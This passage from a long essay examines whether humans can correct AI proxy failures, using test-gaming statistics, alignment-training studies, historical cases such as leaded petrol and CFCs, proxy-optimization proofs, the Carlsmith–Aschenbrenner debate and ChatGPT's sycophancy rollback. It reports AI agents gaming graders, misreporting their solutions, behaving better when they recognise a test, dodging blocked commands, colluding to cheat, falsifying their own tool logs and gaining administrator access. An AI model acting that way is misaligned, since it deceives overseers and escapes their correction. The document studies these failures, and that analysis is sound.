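After developers repair one exploit, an agent can look for another. MIRI describes how, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months and eventually gained administrator control of it. After a crash in early July revealed this, OpenAI removed their access, repaired the holes and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to pass messages through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face soon followed.

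Another approach, inoculation prompting, changes what a model learns from successful gaming. Developers tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable, so a model that games the task is following instructions. Anthropic trained a model on examples of gamed tests with prompts that requested the gaming, and the model did not learn to game tests unprompted. MIRI notes that researchers poorly understand why this works and have found gaps in it, and that the method's developers recommend it only alongside other defences.

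Researchers have continued to find gaming at high rates. The table combines METR's figures for o3, two figures that MIRI collected, and results from a benchmark that peralice (2026) is still developing, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

| When | Model and test | How often it gamed the test |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | o3, a large set of software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
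| February to March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, early version of MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, peralice's benchmark | About 30% on average |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, peralice's benchmark | About 10% on average |

Only the last two figures come from the same test, so the table doesn't show whether gaming has become more or less common since 2025. But those two are encouraging, and Fable 5.2 almost never gamed most of the environments in the benchmark. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the simplest forms of gaming, and suspected the remaining cases were grader errors.

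A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported its own solutions. The numbers it claimed to have used differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. On another task with known flaws, it tailored its program to the test and did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the grader measured. peralice thought that Fable 5.2 lied, exaggerated and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, but took far fewer blatant shortcuts. That pattern is consistent with METR's warning, although peralice didn't establish what caused the improvement.

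In one test environment, peralice added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark that measured behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The line may have worked as a hint to behave well. But if a model recognises tests by itself, testers could badly underestimate what it does elsewhere. A model that cheats 34% of the time in ordinary work and 7% when it recognises a test, and that recognises 80% of tests, would have a measured rate of

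0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% ≈ 12%

These results come from a couple of days' work on an obvious trap, and peralice calls them very tentative. Anthropic's audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers used interpretability tools to examine models' internal activity, and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that none of these figures show whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

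### Training that reaches beyond its examples

A fix would do more than remove the signs of a failure if it made a model behave well in situations it was not trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of achieving this. The researchers placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

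Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the failure rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit. Training directly on test-like dilemmas had not reduced bad behaviour on such audits, and Kutasov and colleagues consider it a risky fix because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

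Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate in that test was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, also carried over, cutting blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In further experiments the benefit survived later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game its tests if its training rewarded gaming.

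Lindsey, at the same company, gave a less favourable judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't. But Lindsey was describing the usual result, after seven more months of experience with newer models.

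Events in between also support Lindsey. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' intrusions into real computer systems that summer partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models but had not removed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

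### Using AI to make the repairs

In a comment on Christiano's 2021 story, Wei Dai asked why researchers would not use AI to improve alignment before things went so far. They could, for example, have AI systems debate each other, or ask several AI advisers to propose training methods and criticise one another's ideas. Christiano thought people in the story did this, but that it might not change the main dynamic. He added that alignment might be hard to solve even with powerful AI assistants working on it. Wei Dai worried that a series of apparently better methods would eventually lock in a wrong answer to a philosophical question.

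Researchers can now partly test Wei Dai's suggestion. In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a model to perform as well as one trained on the correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap for about $18,000. Chen and colleagues then turned to harder cases, in which no set of correct answers defines success.

For each of the ten alignment failures, the agents had three to five tests. For every test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

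closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore had much less to gain from gaming a single test.

Chen and colleagues also kept one test of each failure hidden from the agents. For every failure, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Using several different measures and hiding one of them may therefore be part of the answer to Christiano's story.

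All ten winning repair methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, a loss that the safety tests didn't show. For five of the failures, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had included a check for lost ability, but it used too few questions to detect a drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. They also didn't test whether the safety gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers build many of today's agents.

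According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, but the researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the best evidence so far for Wei Dai's suggestion, because a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so we don't know how the early version would have scored on one that Sonnet 5 had not optimised for.

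### Replacing a worn-out test

Sometimes people find that the measure itself has failed, and they replace it. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI models fix real bugs in open-source software by running each project's tests on their fixes. AI companies long used it to compare their coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

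People caught this proxy failure, but someone had to look at individual problems to do so. Familiar problems raise a score and faulty tests lower it, so the score alone would not have clearly revealed either fault. In principle, a score can give a hint. If the tests for 10% of the problems reject every correct fix, a model that works honestly can't score above 90%, so one that scores 95% must have remembered or gamed some of the answers.

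Fixing faulty tests can also remove a cause of gaming. When a test rejects all correct work, s in the formula above is zero and only gaming earns a reward. A model trained on enough such tests learns that honest work is sometimes pointless. Scott Alexander writes that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack realised that some of their questions were impossible, then agreed to work together on a way to cheat.

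The replacements measure something closer to what people want. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a test that grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. A change can pass every automatic test and still be too clumsy to accept. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so there is still plenty of room to tell models apart.

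But a harder test doesn't make models more honest. The 63% figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from SWE-bench Pro, another successor to the original benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts, and the auditor judged that in most of the successful ones the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Benchmark developers can keep their problems private or restrict internet access, and they have good reason to, because a test that everyone distrusts is useless to them. Users have no such protection, and MIRI cites a Transluce study that found severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

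### The comparison with aviation

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that alignment research consists of fixing individual faults. He was responding in 2026 to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of ability and use AI to research alignment before continuing. "There is no grand theory of why airplanes crash", Decker wrote. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators order inspections. Engineers also test for faults in advance and build in backup systems. Decker expects AI to become safe in the same way, and doubts that anyone can learn much about the faults of systems that don't exist yet.

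Barnett and colleagues relied on the same comparison, which is reasonable because flying became very safe without a general theory of accidents. Much of the evidence above fits it too. People found flaws in SWE-bench Verified by examining it, and Anthropic learned from Claude 4's failures which kinds of training carried over.

Scott Alexander answered with a thought experiment. Decker falls into Hell, where slow, dim-witted demons make him do clerical work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The demons conclude that their method works, and decide to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength and deal with problems as they arise. Alexander asks whether this would work on Decker, who has behaved well only because the demons could still punish him.

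Alexander cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI isn't much like an aeroplane. The agents chose leaders and divided the work. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own behaviour, whereas an aircraft doesn't tamper with its flight recorder. METR's investigators found 96 agents with falsified records of the tools they had used.

Training an AI system against a monitor can shift failures out of view, whereas a crack in a wing doesn't move to the part that inspectors skip. This happens because training leaves behind whatever the monitor rarely catches, and it doesn't depend on the system having human motives. If a repair removes ten visible incidents but four return in a form nobody sees, the official record improves by ten when the real improvement is six, and the four hidden incidents may also last longer.

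The thought experiment is less convincing as a prediction. Decker arrives in Hell already wanting to be free, and the beatings don't change that wish. But training can change what a model tends to pursue as well as punish what it does, though Alexander accepts that nobody knows in detail what it changes. A child punished for stealing biscuits might come to see that stealing is wrong, or might learn not to get caught, and Alexander thinks training probably has some of both effects. He adds that cheating learned in this kind of training doesn't seem to spread immediately to very different situations, and that companies appear committed to fixing the problem that led to the attack.

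Air crash investigators also rely on flight recorders, which keep an account that the aircraft can't alter. AI developers could likewise store records where agents can't reach them, and test each repair with an audit that wasn't used to make it. Chen and colleagues did this by using the operating system to keep hidden tests away from their agents. But such a test stays independent only until someone starts training models to pass it, so developers would have to keep preparing new ones.

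## Whether correction comes before it is too late

A repair that fixes the cause of a failure can still come too late if the harm becomes irreversible first. The delay between noticing a failure and completing an effective repair varies enormously. An AI company can withdraw a model within hours, but governments took most of a century to get lead out of petrol.

### How much delay people can afford

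Suppose that a harm doubles every d months, and that it becomes irreversible once it is R times as large as when people first noticed it. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), so the longest delay people can afford is

T = d · log₂(R)

| Harm doubles every | Affordable delay if R = 1,000 | Affordable delay if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 10 years | about 3 years |
| 3.6 months | about 3 years | 1 year |
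| 1 month | 10 months | about 3 months |

The last column describes people who notice the same harm late, after it has already grown a hundredfold.

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how fast the harm in the slow failure story would grow, and many harms grow steadily, level off or shrink by themselves. The 3.6 months come from METR, which reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about that often. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. This measures ability, and harm could grow faster or slower than ability, or not at all.

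The formula still shows which efforts would gain the most time. Doubling the harm society can withstand would double R but add only one doubling period to the delay, whereas halving the growth rate of the harm would double the whole delay. The resilience Kapoor and Narayanan advocate would therefore help much more if it slowed the spread of harm than if it only raised how much society could absorb.

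### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

In 1922, a few months before American drivers could buy petrol containing lead, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that it might seriously endanger public health. Two years later, five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The government called a conference, and in 1926 an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended more research. For the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research. They regarded the lead in people's bodies as natural, which was hard to disprove because almost everyone had some. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the usual level was far above the natural one. The American government ordered the first reductions in the lead added to petrol in 1973.

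Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded gasoline, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

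| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Evidence widely accepted | Late 1970s | Between 1985 and 1988 |
| First national limits in the United States | 1973 | 1978 (spray cans) |
| Effective ban | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in the rest |
| Time from warning to first ban | 74 years | 22 years |

The dates for accepted evidence are approximate, because some scientists were convinced much earlier. In both cases the United States set its first limits before everyone agreed about the harm.

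Governments phased out CFCs faster than leaded gasoline, partly because the evidence was clearer. Scientists could measure ozone over Antarctica and compare it with earlier decades, and the manufacturers had no control over the measurements. Lead gradually harmed nearly everybody, so there was no obvious unexposed group for comparison. The incentives also differed. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Lead's producers had no such replacement to sell, and the American government acted in 1973 partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution rules.

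If a harm becomes irreversible after growing a thousandfold, correction that takes 22 years arrives in time only if the harm doubles no faster than about every 26 months. If correction takes 74 years, the doubling time must be more than seven years. Harms from AI may grow faster than this if AI changes society quickly.

But a company can replace software much faster than a country can replace its cars, and in June 2026 the American government had two AI models taken off the market within days of deciding to act. That speed shortens only the last part of the delay. With lead and CFCs, most of the delay came from establishing the harm and agreeing to act, and an AI system that nobody has shown to be harmful will stay in use even if its owner could easily switch it off.

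The two cases may also make correction look more likely than it is, because people eventually corrected both. A list of past corrections can't include a harm that nobody has traced to its cause. Even the quicker correction came too late to prevent lasting damage, since CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s.

### Updating the proxy

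People can revise a proxy while using it, without waiting for a disaster. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is enough. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means having less of another.

Their example is a company that recommends content and cares about four things: advertising revenue (a), the quality of users' engagement (b), the diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (w). The total value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space impose the constraint

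a² + b² + c² + w² ≤ 100

The company can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so its proxy is a + b. Suppose it starts with a feed that does well on diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6 | 18.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

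The proxy rises throughout, while the total value rises a little and then falls well below where it began. If the system reaches a stable state, it leaves every attribute outside the proxy at its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those attributes could have raised the proxy instead.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed proxy of this kind can make people worse off without limit under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, choosing better attributes for the proxy doesn't prevent the loss unless the proxy includes every attribute.

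They then let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. The proxy should consist of the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement and about 0.08 for the other two, so a + b is the right proxy. It remains right until all four attributes reach 5, when their sensitivities are equal. After that, diversity and well-being matter more, and the company has to change its proxy or stop.

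Revising the proxy works only if people do it often enough. Let v be the fastest rate at which the system changes the world, δ the time between revisions, and ρ how far the world can move before the current proxy stops being a good guide. Each interval is sure to bring an improvement if

v · δ ≤ ρ

A system that changes the world ten times as fast therefore needs checking ten times as often. This mathematically supports both sides of the dispute. Critics of the slow failure story are right that imperfect proxies can keep making people better off as long as people keep correcting them, and the pessimists are right that a correction process that works today can fail just because the systems speed up.

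The guarantee also requires that the system not waste resources, meaning that it takes from the neglected attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy. Otherwise, it might destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. The system also must not hinder people from changing the proxy.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, raises two objections to the proof of harm. One is that value need not fall at all if the neglected attributes can't sink very low. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero, and the total value is x + y. Resources limit them to

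2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

A system that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness (x) at about 4.25 and beauty (y) at 0. If both started at 3, the total drops from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, so people are better off even though no beauty is left. The lower limit on beauty prevents a worse outcome.

Neth also objects that the proof excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. This restriction is strange because proxies could do great harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get.

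Neth replaces the disputed condition with a simpler one. The new condition holds if some neglected attribute is above its minimum today, and any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. When it holds, a system that fully maximises the proxy leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. An academic department that rewards members for the number of papers they publish probably meets the condition, since no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all the significant ones. In the happiness and beauty example, the condition holds for a start at 3 but not for a start at 2.

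The criticism of updating is more damaging to those who trust correction. To choose the right proxy each time, people must know how much each attribute currently contributes to what they want, including attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth suggests a less demanding method called chill optimization, in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and try to find a better one. They then only need to know whether life is getting better or worse. Neth concedes that even this can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or the change may have another cause, and that an AI system might resist being stopped.

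The proofs by Neth and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concern what eventually happens, so they cannot show how long the harm takes to appear. NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) with a favourable review, which raised a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The paper's model is better read as an explanation of why speed matters than as a forecast.

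Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. They agree that people can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. In one example, a utility company judges a coding agent by the number of power cuts and by simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that cause most shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The figures improve until there is a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would have done little damage, because nobody would have accepted its code.

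They calculate the minimum amount of information about people's wishes that an objective must contain to be safe. Under their assumptions, this is at least

K / p

where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and K, measured in bits, grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Marklund and colleagues think that the total would be far beyond reach for a real agent, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives. But this depends on their guesses about size. If K were 4 bits and p one in a million, the minimum would be 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any company could supply. The basic version of the proof also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. They relax this assumption in a second version, but only for groups of outcomes that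 are all equally good.

They propose limiting how capable the system is, or how hard it optimises, and prove that an agent with the right limits can do better than no agent. In the updating model, such limits mean keeping v low, which gives people time to find each failure while they can still survive it.

### How a bad state becomes permanent

A delay matters only if something eventually stops people from turning back. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could do this in Christiano's story, and finds precedents for them in climate change, the adoption of farming and the British colonisation of New Zealand.

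| Mechanism | How it could prevent correction | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up the system falls behind those who keep it | Power companies that burn fossil fuels because their rivals do |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the system lobby against limits | Five oil companies that spent €251 million on lobbying the EU |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so people disagree in good faith | Māori tribes that gained from trade with the British at first |
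| Dependency and lost skills | People can no longer manage without the system | Farming communities that had grown too large to live by foraging |
| Opposition | The systems themselves resist attempts to change them | British settlers who broke agreements, confiscated land and fought |

The mechanisms near the top of the table mainly cause delay, while dependency and opposition could make the situation permanent. Clarke illustrates dependency with electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would look for ways to modify the network and question the research, but they would be very unlikely to switch it off. Similarly, a society that had closed most of its medical and law schools because AI did the work could not quickly go back to human doctors and lawyers.

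New Zealand is the closest precedent. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. By Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30% of the country in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the settlers were established, they no longer needed to keep the Māori on their side. Rohin Shah thought this was quite similar to how he would expect such a failure to happen with AI, and considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in.

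But the British wanted land and power from early on. Using them as a model for AI assumes that AI systems will also want power, which critics doubt. One commenter raised this objection to the whole list, arguing that even if people can't live without AI, they can still improve it, as YouTube improved a system that had originally maximised clicks. People would always depend on AI, but they could fix badly aimed systems unless those systems resisted correction. This objection led Christiano to name power-seeking as the main route to lock-in.

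The history of farming supports the commenter's distinction. Clarke cites the view that farming made people's lives worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. Farmers could not go back to foraging, but their descendants eventually improved farming. A failure that people can correct in principle may still do harm for many generations if they are slow to understand it.

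Climate change differs in another way, because physical changes to the climate make some of the damage permanent even if every government later agrees on what to do. Delay alone is enough to make correction come too late, even if no system resists it.

Clarke is unsure whether faster change would help or hurt. People may miss or ignore the warnings if damage builds too slowly. Rapid damage is more likely to alarm them into acting together, but it leaves less time to act, and if it is too rapid, the first warning may come with the catastrophe. On balance, Clarke thinks faster change is probably worse because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed, and suggests describing the early signs in advance. Such a description would shorten the argument over whether the harm is real, which lasted decades for lead and was the longest part of the delay.

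### Carlsmith's estimate and Aschenbrenner's dissent

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the chance that correction fails. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. He asked whether such systems might seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

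Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of Carlsmith's report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, was the reviewer who disagreed most strongly about correction. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
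|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| Correction fails, and nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 20% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
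| All six | about 5% | about 0.5% |

So even after a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would regain control. The disagreement about the first step is now largely outdated, because by 2026 AI systems could out-argue champion debaters and plan a joint attack on a real company. If that step is set to 100% and the others are unchanged, Carlsmith's total rises to about 8% and Aschenbrenner's to about 2%.

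Carlsmith expected weaker systems to provide warning shots, which are visible failures short of catastrophe, such as lying to people or breaking out of a test environment. He thought these should come as early as possible, while the systems are easy to control and there is time to respond. But he gave three reasons they might not be enough. People may recognise a problem but be unable to solve it, or may remove only its visible signs. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would catch, so warnings may become rarer even if the underlying problem is as bad as before. And some companies or governments may carry on because they think the risk is small or the reward is worth it.

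He compared the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions were still causing growing damage when he wrote. He noted that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace, which would help.

Carlsmith left open whether an AI system that sought power would get it. It might need money, computers, stolen passwords, human helpers or control of factories, and people would defend all of these with AI tools of their own. He also argued that people could lose control to many AI systems, even if the systems competed fiercely with one another and none took over the world. Chimpanzees, he pointed out, have lost control of their future to humans as a group, though no single human rules the planet.

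He also expected serious incidents to set off wider corrective feedback. Companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws, and governments might agree to ban certain systems. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build far fewer reactors, and human cloning never became an industry. But he thought this feedback could fail if AI advanced very quickly, if safe systems stayed less competitive than unsafe ones, or if the systems behaved well until getting caught would have few consequences for them. A lasting correction would have to address the causes of repeated failures, above all the difficulty of building safe systems that can compete.

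Aschenbrenner thought correction would be much easier. In his view, society already consists of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. One of his examples was China, which he described as a probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Other countries nevertheless contained it. Another was Amazon, which has great power and its own aims but still mostly serves its customers. A dangerous AI system would likewise have to deal with many other AI systems, including specialised ones that defend computer networks. It would also need a lot of computing power, which governments could cut off by stopping chip shipments or, in the worst case, bombing data centres.

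He also argued that modern societies tend to be too cautious about new technology. The American authorities suspended a Covid vaccine because of extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. By his account, no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although such trials might have produced vaccines six months sooner and given the country that ran them a huge advantage. This is a good challenge to the argument from competition, which implies that some country would have taken the risk. Carlsmith found it useful but replied that research on making viruses more dangerous is evidence of the opposite.

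Aschenbrenner's main reason for optimism was that a takeover seemed to require many different systems to fail in the same way and deceive people together for years. American and Chinese military AI, for example, would have to cooperate even though their makers had built them to fight each other. Carlsmith answered that systems could fail in the same way without agreeing to. If nobody knew how to make a powerful system safe, everyone who built one would build an unsafe one. He also doubted that people could reliably use one unsafe system to control another, since making it strong enough to win would mean giving it more power.

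The events of summer 2026 support each of them on different points. Hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models joined the attack on Hugging Face, so similar systems can fail together more readily than Aschenbrenner expected. But the copies all came from one company, so the attack is little evidence of whether rival systems would cooperate. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks, much as Aschenbrenner would have predicted, but by then the models had been exploiting an internal system for more than two months.

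Aschenbrenner could also imagine people stopping a particularly frightening AI system, then declaring a moratorium on similar systems while they used more specialised AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith thought only a narrow range of failures could have this effect. They would have to be frightening enough for every major country to halt a very profitable industry, but too weak to succeed. If AI ability grows quickly, systems may spend little time in that range.

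The two men also disagreed about which failures people would leave uncorrected. Aschenbrenner accepted that AI might do damage on the scale of climate change, but he thought people would fight anything that looked like a real takeover. He therefore expected most of the systems they allowed to gain power to be slightly wrong, like one that maximised national income and neglected opera. He thought this might be no worse than how people already run the world, which is partly why he put the chance that losing power would be catastrophic at only 50%.

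This matters for the slow failure story because its failures are the kind Aschenbrenner expected people to tolerate. He argued that people would fight back against threats they recognised, and for the rest he relied mostly on the result being acceptable. Carlsmith doubted that it would be. He thought a system that maximised national income would break the present connection between income and human welfare. He also didn't believe that people would lose power just because they were content to give it up. He expected that in most such cases they would want to stop what was happening but be unable to.

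## Two real cases judged from start to finish

Two proxy failures now have long enough records to judge against all six conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Social media companies have ranked posts by engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, for well over a decade, and it took until 2026 for an American court to limit how one of them treats teenagers.

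### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, then the default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' approval was the proxy for the intended goal of useful and honest help.

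A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, and training gives approval a weight of w:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the honest answer as long as w is below one third, so raising w from 30% to 40% makes it favour flattery, even though nobody decided to reward flattery. Several changes that each look harmless could together have the same effect, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened.

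Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it every day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

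The team responsible for the chatbot's tone disagreed with the figures and found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

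People could tell that the work was bad before it reached the public, so the second condition held. But the experts had only their judgement to offer, and OpenAI relied instead on several favourable numbers.

The public noticed almost at once. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About four days passed between full release and full withdrawal.

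Users liked HH in tests and hated it in public, which can happen because test results are averages. If 2% of users strongly dislike a change, a test with 2,000 people contains 40 of them, and their views barely move the average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same 2% would be 10 million people, who could also show one another their worst examples.

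OpenAI had a good reason to act because people were mocking its main product. It could restore the old version with little effort and without any rival's agreement. The third and fourth conditions therefore held easily.

The fifth is less clear. Changing the standing instructions addressed the symptoms, while the rollback removed the update that had caused them. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let bad behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good. These changes directly address the decision that went wrong. The company also blamed short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better proxy, but users who enjoy flattery may remain satisfied with it for months. Christiano expected this type of repair, in which people replace a measure with a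 similar one that covers a longer period.

### The flattery that stayed

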